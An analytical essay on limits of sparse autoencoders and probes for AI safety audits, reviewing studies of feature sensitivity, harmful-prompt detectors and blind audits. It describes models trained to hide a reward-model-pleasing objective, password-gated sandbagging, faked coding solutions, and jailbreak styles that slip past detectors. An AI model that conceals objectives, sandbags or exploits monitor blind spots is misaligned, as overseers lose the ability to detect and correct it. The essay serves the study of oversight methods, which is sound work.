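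The most important property for a clean result is a feature's sensitivity, or how reliably it is active when its concept is present. It is equivalent to a monitor's recall. Templeton and colleagues mainly measured specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features, and the strong activations nearly always fitted the label. They found sensitivity harder to quantify and left it to later work, apart from a basic check. In that check, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. A fair sample of a model's deceptions is much harder to collect than sentences about a bridge.

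### Concepts without a feature

The same team looked directly for gaps in the dictionaries. Claude could list every London borough and name streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. Their search could have missed some. For each borough, they checked only the five most active features on the last token of a prompt. Claude described what activates each feature, and a person decided whether the description singled out the borough, so a feature with a vague description would not have counted.

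A missing feature also doesn't prove that the information is missing from the reconstruction. A dictionary could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York state. An auditor searching for a feature labelled "New York City" would then find none.

Whether a concept gets its own feature depends mostly on how often it appears in the training text. The researchers checked this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The chance of finding a feature passed 50% when a concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, which is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. For a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens, the researchers would expect to need about a billion live features, some 80 times as many as that dictionary had.

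The computation needed for training would rise faster than the number of features. If each concept has to appear a fixed number of times during training, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Computation is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so 80 times the features would take about 80 × 80, or 6,400, times as much. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of all the features. Finding them all at every layer with their methods would have taken more computing power than training Claude.

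The general concept of deception isn't rare, so a large dictionary will have features for it. The dictionary is more likely to lack features for specific things, such as the trigger for a particular backdoor or a distinction that matters only to the model's own conduct. The training text for the dictionaries made this problem worse because it contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users. The features still responded sensibly to such conversations, and even to images, which were also missing from the training text. This is evidence that familiar concepts carry over to new settings, but it doesn't show that the dictionary covers concepts specific to those settings.

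### GPT-4 at a tenth of the compute

Gao and colleagues found that when they replaced GPT-4's original activations with the reconstruction from their 16-million-feature dictionary, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. In a footnote, they report that the reconstruction explains 98.2% of performance, relative to a baseline with the activations set to zero.

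This is close to the case in Greenblatt's argument, where an explanation that scores about 98% is only as good as a much weaker model. The agreement with his estimate is partly luck, because he had other baselines in mind. Setting the activations to zero at this point in the network does enormous damage, so even a very poor explanation can score highly. Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with training compute for that reason.

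We can't tell from the loss figure which abilities disappeared, so a dangerous one could be among them even if a search through the features finds nothing dangerous. The test on hard problems that Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed would help settle this.

The figure also makes the dictionary look more complete than it is. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at only one layer of GPT-4. A full account of the model would need dictionaries at every layer, and their errors could add up. They also used passages of only 64 tokens, which they say may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. Sabotaging a software project would take far more tokens.

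Finally, the score counts every feature, whether or not anyone understands it. In GPT-4 especially, a large share of random activations didn't fit a single clear concept. A plausible label can also be too broad. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score on a common automated measure.

To see how much of GPT-2 Small people could explain, Gao and colleagues replaced its real feature values with values predicted from simple text patterns. The predicted values explained more of the model than a table of word pairs would. This is progress for an automatic method, but it is far from explaining how GPT-4 writes a program.

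### Why more features may not be enough

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of this work, estimated that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. A formula in the paper suggests that even this might leave a good deal out. Gao and colleagues fitted the reconstruction error, as a share of the variance, to the number of features n and the number active at a time k:

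L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't contain n, so adding features can't reduce it. With 128 features active at a time, the formula gives the following errors.

| Number of features | Part that falls with size | Part that remains | Total variance missing |
|---|---|---|---|
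| 16 million | 5.5% | 17.7% | 23% |
| 1.6 billion | 2.0% | 17.7% | 20% |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.4% | 17.7% | 18% |

A dictionary 100,000 times larger would thus remove less than a quarter of the error. Doubling k, the number of active features, lowers the fixed part of the error by only about 6%. The last two rows go far beyond any dictionary that had been trained, so I would not rely on the exact percentages. That a fixed part exists is better supported, because including it substantially improved the fit. Larger models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active features.

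Gao and colleagues were surprised by the fixed part and suggested that some of the structure in the activations may not be sparse. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* took up this puzzle, using openly available dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Its researchers looked for the matrix B that best predicts the residual from the original activation, and so divided the residual into two parts:

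x − x̂ = Bx + e

Here Bx is the predictable, linear part of the residual and e is the rest. Bx accounted for between 15% and 72% of the residual, depending on the dictionary. The researchers tested whether B merely corrects the shrinkage of known features and found that this doesn't explain most of the effect.

In the middle layers of Gemma 2, with the number of active features fixed, the nonlinear part e stayed about the same size while the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude. All of the improvement came from the linear part, Bx. The researchers infer that features the dictionary hasn't learned yet are mostly in Bx, and that e contains something else. When they trained a new autoencoder on each part, the one trained on e had higher error and less interpretable features.

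If this is right, a larger dictionary can recover some of what a smaller one misses, but another part of the activations may have no short description in terms of fixed directions. Leaving out either part worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so an auditor can't ignore either as noise. The limit may not be permanent, though, because using dictionary outputs from earlier layers noticeably reduced this second, nonlinear part.

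Large dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so a second dictionary may well miss what the first missed.

These experiments show that the residual contains information the model uses, but they do not show that it contains a dangerous plan in any model. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It found that harmful behaviour suppressed by fixing refusal-related features could be restored, mainly through the residual, while those features stayed near their imposed values. Controlling a feature therefore does not guarantee control of the behaviour its label describes.

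### Different dictionaries, different features

Enumerating a model's features would be more convincing if every good dictionary produced the same list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a dictionary's features are complete and atomic, meaning they don't break down into simpler ones. They compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same model, including GPT-2 Small dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 features.

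To test completeness, the researchers moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary's reconstruction improved, the added feature carried information that the dictionary had lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the feature duplicated something already there, and the researchers could use it to replace the matching features in the smaller dictionary. Larger dictionaries had features of both kinds, so the smaller ones had missed some information altogether and described other things more coarsely.

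That result alone would favour larger dictionaries, but size also changes how a dictionary divides up the same information. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the second arrangement, even though "blue" and "square" no longer have their own features.

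Leask and colleagues found many such combinations in real dictionaries by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. These directions resembled features in smaller dictionaries. Larger dictionaries are therefore more complete, but their features are less atomic. The researchers conclude that the choice of size is subjective and should depend on the task.

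A list of dangerous features has the same problem. A small dictionary might have one "deception" feature that is active in novels, sales talk and false reports, while a large one might spread deception across hundreds of narrower features, and the list would have to include all the relevant ones. A combination that was too rare in the training text might have no feature. An auditor could cover more cases by searching several dictionaries of different sizes, but no size is known to make the list complete.

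### How 99.96% can hide a third of the content

Two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, can still contain different features. In a comparison by Paulo and Belrose, only about 30% of features in Llama 3 8B recurred when the researchers changed the random starting values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites this result and attributes an important part of the difference to massive activations, which occur in many language models and also make the usual quality score misleading.

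In these models, a few entries of the activation vector have enormous values at a few positions in the text. These "massive activations" can be mostly independent of the input. They draw attention from other tokens and seem to be used for the network's internal bookkeeping. Because variance depends on squared size, they can account for most of the total variance. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan tested, a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

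Let w be the share of the variance along this direction. The total unexplained share is then a weighted average:

U_total = w × U_PC1 + (1 − w) × U_rest

Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, reported 99.96% of variance explained, so U_total was 0.04%. But they left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Since they rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, we can set U_PC1 to zero and solve for the weight of everything else:

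1 − w = 0.04% / 33.0% ≈ 0.12%

All the variance that distinguishes one passage from another in other ways is squeezed into about a tenth of one percent of the total. A dictionary that consisted only of PC1, with no feature for any other concept, would already report about 99.88%. Going from there to 99.96% means capturing two-thirds of the rest, and the remaining 0.04% is the missing third. (The paper's unrounded figures put the rest at 0.11%.)

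The 98.2% for GPT-4 is flattering for a similar reason. One large, easy component dominates the scale in both cases, so a dictionary can score near 100% even if it captures the difficult part poorly. But the measures differ, and the Qwen result doesn't imply that the GPT-4 dictionary missed a third of its content. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same length before training, which reduces the effect of massive activations. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all activations by the same factor, which doesn't change any direction's share. If Claude 3 Sonnet had a dominant direction, its dictionaries may have captured less than 65% of the rest.

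PC1 also distorts the search for important features. A dictionary can reconstruct it with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly in other directions and cancel each other's errors. The set tends to differ between training runs. Removing one feature from the set leaves the others' errors uncancelled and damages the model's predictions, so that feature looks very important. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An auditor who began with the top-ranked features would mostly be studying ones that another training run would not reproduce.

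A fairly simple remedy is to remove PC1 from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. When Delisle and Tan did this, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, from about 33% to 22%, but by less than 5% in other models. Across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of features had a match in another run, even with the remedy.

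This instability matters less if different dictionaries express the same information in different ways. Delisle and Tan cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the spaces spanned by the features largely recur even when the individual features don't, and that the stable features carry most of the useful information. That is reassuring for reconstruction, but a watch list consists of individual features. If a search finds no feature for a dangerous concept, training another dictionary might still produce one.

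### Dictionaries for newer models

Delisle and Tan used small dictionaries and mostly models released by 2024, so better results are possible now. They also examined Gemma Scope 2, a newer set of published dictionaries for Google's Gemma models. Its unexplained share of variance outside PC1 was about 2.1 times the reported unexplained share, compared with about 890 times for Qwen-2.5-7B. At that ratio, a Gemma dictionary that reports 90% of variance explained would still leave about 21% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

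In one study, He and colleagues used dictionary features to steer whether models refuse requests, choosing the most effective feature for each model by experiment. Such work makes features easier to study and use, but it has the same limit as the steering experiments on Claude. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness and difficulty scaling up among the field's open problems.

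For closed models, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes, because nobody can train or run a dictionary without the model's activations. OpenAI released its dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, but for GPT-4 it released a viewer that lets people browse the features without applying them to new conversations. Anthropic withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on some of its graphs. For a search that finds nothing in a current model to be informative, the developer would need to publish the equivalent of GPT-4's 10% figure, the error outside any dominant direction, and the sensitivity of the features on its watch list. Sensitivity matters most, but measuring it requires confirmed examples of the behaviour.

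## Detecting harmful requests: sparse features against simple probes

Confirmed examples are much easier to get when the danger is in the user's request, because researchers can write harmful requests themselves. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such requests to test whether dictionary features were useful in practice. Their team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, but nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against. So the team compared features with a linear probe on a task that people outside the field care about. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, had agreed in the 2023 debate that a probe was the obvious thing to try first.

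### DeepMind's test

The task was to recognise harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight chat model from Google. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model past its safety training. They still counted as harmful if the jailbreak stopped the model from refusing. Other prompts were harmless instructions that contained alarming text, such as a request to count the words in it, so a detector that only reacted to alarming words would get these wrong.

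The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, both public collections. To test the detectors on unfamiliar material, the team used 3,850 prompts from other sources, including harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake. The test prompts also used different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

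A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. The feature-based detectors worked the same way but used the values of one to 50 dictionary features instead. The team expected these detectors to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector with few inputs is less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

The team scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. A detector using about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.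 Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A near-perfect score can also mean that the test is easy. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), probes separated harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions with about 99.7% accuracy at early, middle and late layers of three versions of a Llama model. The paper notes that this doesn't show the information affects the model's responses. The probes could also be detecting differences in style between the two collections. DeepMind found one such difference in its own data when one of the best-performing features seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team then cleaned up the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores somewhat understate what the features contributed.

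### Why a probe can keep what a dictionary drops

The probe's weighted sum has two parts:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂)

Here w is the list of learned weights, and x − x̂ is the residual, which a detector built on the dictionary can't use.

Training can push a sign of harmful intent into the residual even when the dictionary is working as designed. DeepMind's dictionaries were trained to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for each active feature. Suppose an activation has two perpendicular components, one of size 10 for the topic and one of size 1 for the user's intent. A feature that captures a component of size a reduces the error by a² and adds λ to the penalty, so it lowers the total only if a² is greater than λ. If λ is 4, the dictionary captures the topic, which reduces the error by 100, but omits the intent, which would reduce it by only 1. It then captures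 100/101, or 99%, of the activation's squared length and nothing about the intent. A probe is trained only to separate harmful from harmless prompts, so it can put all its weight on the small component.

The real loss was less extreme. A linear probe trained on x̂ instead of x had an AUROC only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The original probe misranked roughly one in 1,000 pairs of unfamiliar prompts, and the probe trained on the reconstruction misranked about one in 20. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss. With a dictionary further trained on chat data, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039.

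There may be causes other than missing information. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If so, even a perfect dictionary would have no short list of features for it. Accidental patterns may also have features as clear as the real signs of harm. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The same comparison on 113 tasks

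DeepMind's result might not hold for tasks other than detecting harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse features with simple probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two aren't fully independent.

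The researchers tested feature-based probes under standard conditions and four harder ones in which they thought features might help: very little training data, few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. For the standard conditions and the first two harder ones, they simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They checked whether adding feature-based probes to five ordinary methods improved the final result. Under standard conditions, the practitioner would have chosen a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The results were similar with scarce or unbalanced data. For wrong labels and unfamiliar test data, the researchers compared a feature-based probe directly with logistic regression, and the feature-based probe did worse on average.

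Feature-based probes beat the ordinary ones on only 2.2% of the datasets. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they used feature values from the whole prompt while the ordinary probes still used only its last token. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt. In a post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results kept disappearing when they looked for a stronger baseline.

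A feature can fail to detect text that its label describes, which is particularly relevant to a search for dangerous features. A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it wasn't active at all on the French for "living room". The label correctly described the text that activated the feature, but someone who relied on the label would have concluded that the French sentences didn't mention living rooms.

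DeepMind's team decided to do less basic research on sparse autoencoders for now. It based the decision on several negative results, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues, and said its own experiment alone wouldn't have justified it. It also cited work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat features at detecting deceptive behaviour. The team kept dictionaries as one of its tools and thought they would still be useful for investigating puzzling failures, but no longer expected them to transform the field.

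### Features that stay silent on their own subject

The living-room feature has low sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues had left sensitivity to later work, and Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found a way to estimate it for thousands of features in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They collect 15 passages that activate a feature and have a language model write ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The language model never sees the feature's label, so a badly worded label can't distort the result.

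Most features did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels predicted their activity well, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those scored 0.2 or less. Ten passages per feature is a small sample, but a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.86 would score 0.5 or less by chance under 1% of the time. Bad test passages don't seem to explain the failures. Human raters judged 79% of the test passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from passages that did, compared with 83% of the test passages that activated it.

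If we treat sensitivity as recall, we can calculate how much an inactive feature should reassure an auditor. In the table, we assume no false alarms and a 10% prior probability that the feature's concept is present.

| Feature | Sensitivity | Odds fall by a factor of at most | Chance that the concept is present anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in dictionaries of 65,000 features | about 0.93 | 14 | 0.8% |
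| Average in dictionaries of 1 million features | about 0.86 | 7 | 1.5% |
| Upper limit for the weakest 82 of the 1,347 | 0.5 | 2 | 5.3% |
| Upper limit for the weakest 23 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 8.2% |

Larger dictionaries contain more concepts, but their features are less reliable on average. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive because a narrower one, such as "algebra", is active instead.

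These estimates are probably optimistic for a safety screen. The new passages resemble ones that already activate the feature, so a feature that works only in English can score well. Tian and colleagues also had to leave out features that were active fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens or that needed a longer passage to become active. For the dictionary with the 1,347 features, only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features passed these filters. A feature for a rare kind of sabotage would probably have been filtered out.

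### Probes in a deployed product

Since DeepMind's comparison, probes have gone into commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes research that informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested several designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe reuses activations the model already computes, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the prompt.

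The simplest linear probe, which averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt, failed badly on long prompts. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them harmless code. If a harmful request takes up 90 of 900,000 tokens and scores 10 on each, while everything else scores zero, the average is 0.001, far too low to notice. The probe the researchers selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which in this example would be 10. But keeping the highest score gives a long prompt many more chances to cause a false alarm. One design that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

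The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed. The last column is for the selected probe, again assuming no false alarms.

| Kind of attack | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | Odds fall by a factor of at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 12 |
| Request inside a very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 33 |
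| Conversation that gradually turns harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% | 3.8 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 41 |
| Request rewritten as a story to hide it | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 2.4 |

Some of these misses resulted from the researchers' decision to count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and users dislike wrongful refusals. A developer who wanted to rule out attacks would set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms. In the best arrangement, the probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues compared probes with language models, not with dictionary features, so their results don't show how well dictionary features would perform on the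 same prompts.

A near-perfect AUROC on one test may guarantee little about how a detector will perform on other prompts. The AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks prompts within a test set. If every score in a new set were lower by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC would be unchanged, but a detector with a fixed threshold could miss every attack. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

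### Finding dangers that nobody has named

In all of these comparisons, somebody had chosen the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is why dictionaries did badly. Once researchers know what they are looking for and have examples, they can train a probe on the full activations or ask a language model. Unlike either method, a dictionary produces a list of concepts that nobody thought to look for, because it is trained without labels. Researchers have used such lists to find which concepts predict how many people engage with a headline, and which ones a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Peng and colleagues suggest that auditors could use them to look for unexpected concepts that bias a model's answers.

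DeepMind's discovery of the question-mark problem supports this argument, since nobody had thought to train a probe for punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that a feature for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and that in those cases the labels were often wrong. However, an ordinary classifier revealed the same errors. Researchers can find out what such a classifier has learned by running it on a large body of general text and reading the highest-scoring passages. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that this reveals only one coarse pattern, while a dictionary can separate several.

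For an auditor, the harder problem is knowing which features to look at. The headline researchers knew which headlines had done well, and DeepMind knew which prompts were harmful, so both could search for features that matched a known outcome. Someone looking for an unknown danger may have no such outcome and could face millions of features, most of them irrelevant. Auditors have tried this kind of search on models with a planted objective. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proposes looking for anything unusual instead, but unusual inputs are often harmless, and this approach can miss dangerous inputs that look ordinary.

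Features have also done better in some newer work on known dangers. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared features on the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, then steered the model to reverse the changes the jailbreaks caused. On all four models tested, this gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than a standard method that steers the raw activations. The advantage held for kinds of jailbreak they hadn't used to select the features, and for an attack that kept adapting to the model's replies. However, stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions, and a defence based on retraining reached higher peak safety on three of the four models.

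This method avoids two of the weaknesses in DeepMind's test. It often uses tens to hundreds of features instead of a handful, and it adds the residual back after steering, as in the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) also reports that removing certain dictionary directions made a model more resistant to harmful prompts without harming its general reasoning. Both results concern prevention, though, and a defence can make jailbreaks fail more often without providing a reliable way to tell that a particular prompt contains no jailbreak.

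Harmful requests also favour probes because there are thousands of labelled examples, whereas a probe for scheming would have to learn from model organisms or instructed role-play. A dictionary can be trained without labelled examples, but an auditor still needs them to measure the sensitivity of its features. Both methods may also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) illustrates this with three concepts represented in too few dimensions. The training data combines the first concept with the second and the second with the third, and both linear probes and sparse autoencoders fail when the first and third occur together.

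A probe can therefore provide evidence against a danger that somebody has named, and a dictionary may suggest one that nobody has thought of, but neither can establish that the list of dangers is complete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of autoencoder on synthetic data built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The true features of a real model are unknown, so an auditor who read every feature in such a dictionary could not tell that more than nine-tenths of the true ones were missing.

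## Blind audits of models with a planted objective

Blind audits test whether auditors can find a danger without being told what it is. One group of researchers hides a flaw in a model, and another group looks for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with four teams in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Later audits have used many more models, and language models now do much of the auditing.

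### A model trained to please its grader

AI companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model meant to score answers as a person would. If the scores have systematic errors, a chatbot could learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors. One was that reward models give a high score to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on machine-written documents that presented all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

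The model also exploited errors it had only read about. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly. Marks and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just 47 separate habits. At first, the model readily disclosed this objective. The researchers then trained it never to give the real reason for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models give such disclosures low scores.

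The four teams knew that something was wrong with the model, but not what. They had different levels of access to the model and to a sample of its training data. After the teams had done some open-ended investigation, the organisers showed them one of the 52 behaviours. Each team had to explain what caused the behaviour and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which was the only one without the training data, failed.

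### What the features contributed

On the fastest team, one researcher found the decisive evidence in 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the dictionary features that became active. One feature was most active on training passages about errors in reward models, which came from the small part of the data that had taught the model about those errors. A team that found this part could get the full list of errors by reading it or by asking the model what it knew about them.

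Anthropic found the incriminating documents just as well with a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, when it used the same sentence as the query. The feature may therefore have become active simply because the sentence and the documents both discuss unintended behaviour in AI systems. Anthropic had been astonished at first, when the features seemed to have exposed knowledge that the model was hiding. The feature's success also depended on the training data as well as the dictionary, because the team recognised the feature from the training passages that activated it.

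A different test favoured the features. If an auditor sees the model put chocolate in an omelette and wants to know why, a semantic search with the recipe as its query finds only more recipes. But while the model was writing the recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside the ones for cooking. Anthropic switched them on and off and showed that they helped cause the chocolate. Features can therefore connect an odd behaviour to its cause in a case where searching the data fails. However, Anthropic already knew the cause, and an auditor who didn't might have overlooked those features.

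Ordinary questioning produced hints, such as the model rating itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started a private-looking note and let the model continue it, the model sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. Anthropic also had the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training in secrecy didn't apply, and it eventually asked a question about the central part of its own behaviour.

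Access to the training data seems to have mattered most, but the evidence is weak because only one of the four teams failed. Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong. It also said the work doesn't establish whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

### Automated auditors

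A language model can repeat an audit from scratch, unlike human auditors who already know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic described three auditing agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One investigates a model freely, using chat, data search and interpretability tools. On the model from the four-team audit, it found the hidden objective in only 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

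That gain is smaller than it seems, because four independent attempts would already have a 43% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴). The copies may have repeated one another's mistakes, or the combining step may have missed correct answers. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning this game. But it had developed the agent on the same model, which may have inflated the results.

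The second agent builds tests for a specified behaviour. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, so repeating the runs would not help much. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for unspecified bad behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

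Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for *AuditBench*, a larger comparison of tools. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and fake solutions to impossible coding tasks. The researchers made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. They planted the behaviour with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. They report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this concealment training and about 2% after the stronger version.

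The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end it named ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Needs access to internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
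| Many answers for which another model wrote the opening words | No | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the audited model | No | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |

The three best tools used another language model to write varied prompts and gave the agent all the results at once. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

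Access to internals helped only on the easier models. With the weaker concealment training, the five tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the stronger concealment training, these tools did worse than chat by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

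There were exceptions, such as a group of models sceptical of AI regulation. Chat alone revealed their scepticism in 1 of 16 runs, while chat with dictionary features revealed it in 8, because the agent used features for AI governance and regulation to decide what to ask about. However, two of the tools that needed no access to model internals succeeded in 15 runs. For the models that faked solutions to coding tasks, the list included a relevant feature, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

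A reader commenting on the forum version of *AuditBench* called the results a "meaningful negative update" on interpretability for auditing. The concealment training only taught the models to resist questioning, which should have favoured tools that read activations, but those tools still didn't perform best. Another reader replied that the results count against today's tools more than against the whole approach. This is a fair reply for a researcher choosing what to work on, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to judge a model with today's tools.

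To see what we could learn from such an audit of an unfamiliar model, suppose we count a failure to find the planted behaviour as a clean result. In the table, we assume no false alarms and a 10% chance, before the audit, that the model has a hidden flaw.

| Auditor and target | Success rate | Odds fall by a factor of at most | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Anthropic agent, model from the four-team audit | 13% | 1.1 | 8.8% |
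| Many agents combined, same model | 42% | 1.7 | 6.1% |
| *AuditBench*, average tool on the hardest type of model | 22.2% | 1.3 | 8.0% |
| *AuditBench*, chat only | 35.5% | 1.6 | 6.7% |
| *AuditBench*, best tool | 58.0% | 2.4 | 4.5% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent, ten planted behaviours | 70% | 3.3 | 3.2% |

Even these modest figures overstate how well the audits work. The *AuditBench* agent had to name ten behaviours for every model, so it would also have named ten for a model with no hidden behaviour.

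### Audits that include clean models

Only an audit that includes some benign models can measure false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025), a team of auditors examined five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but could have harmless oddities that might look suspicious.

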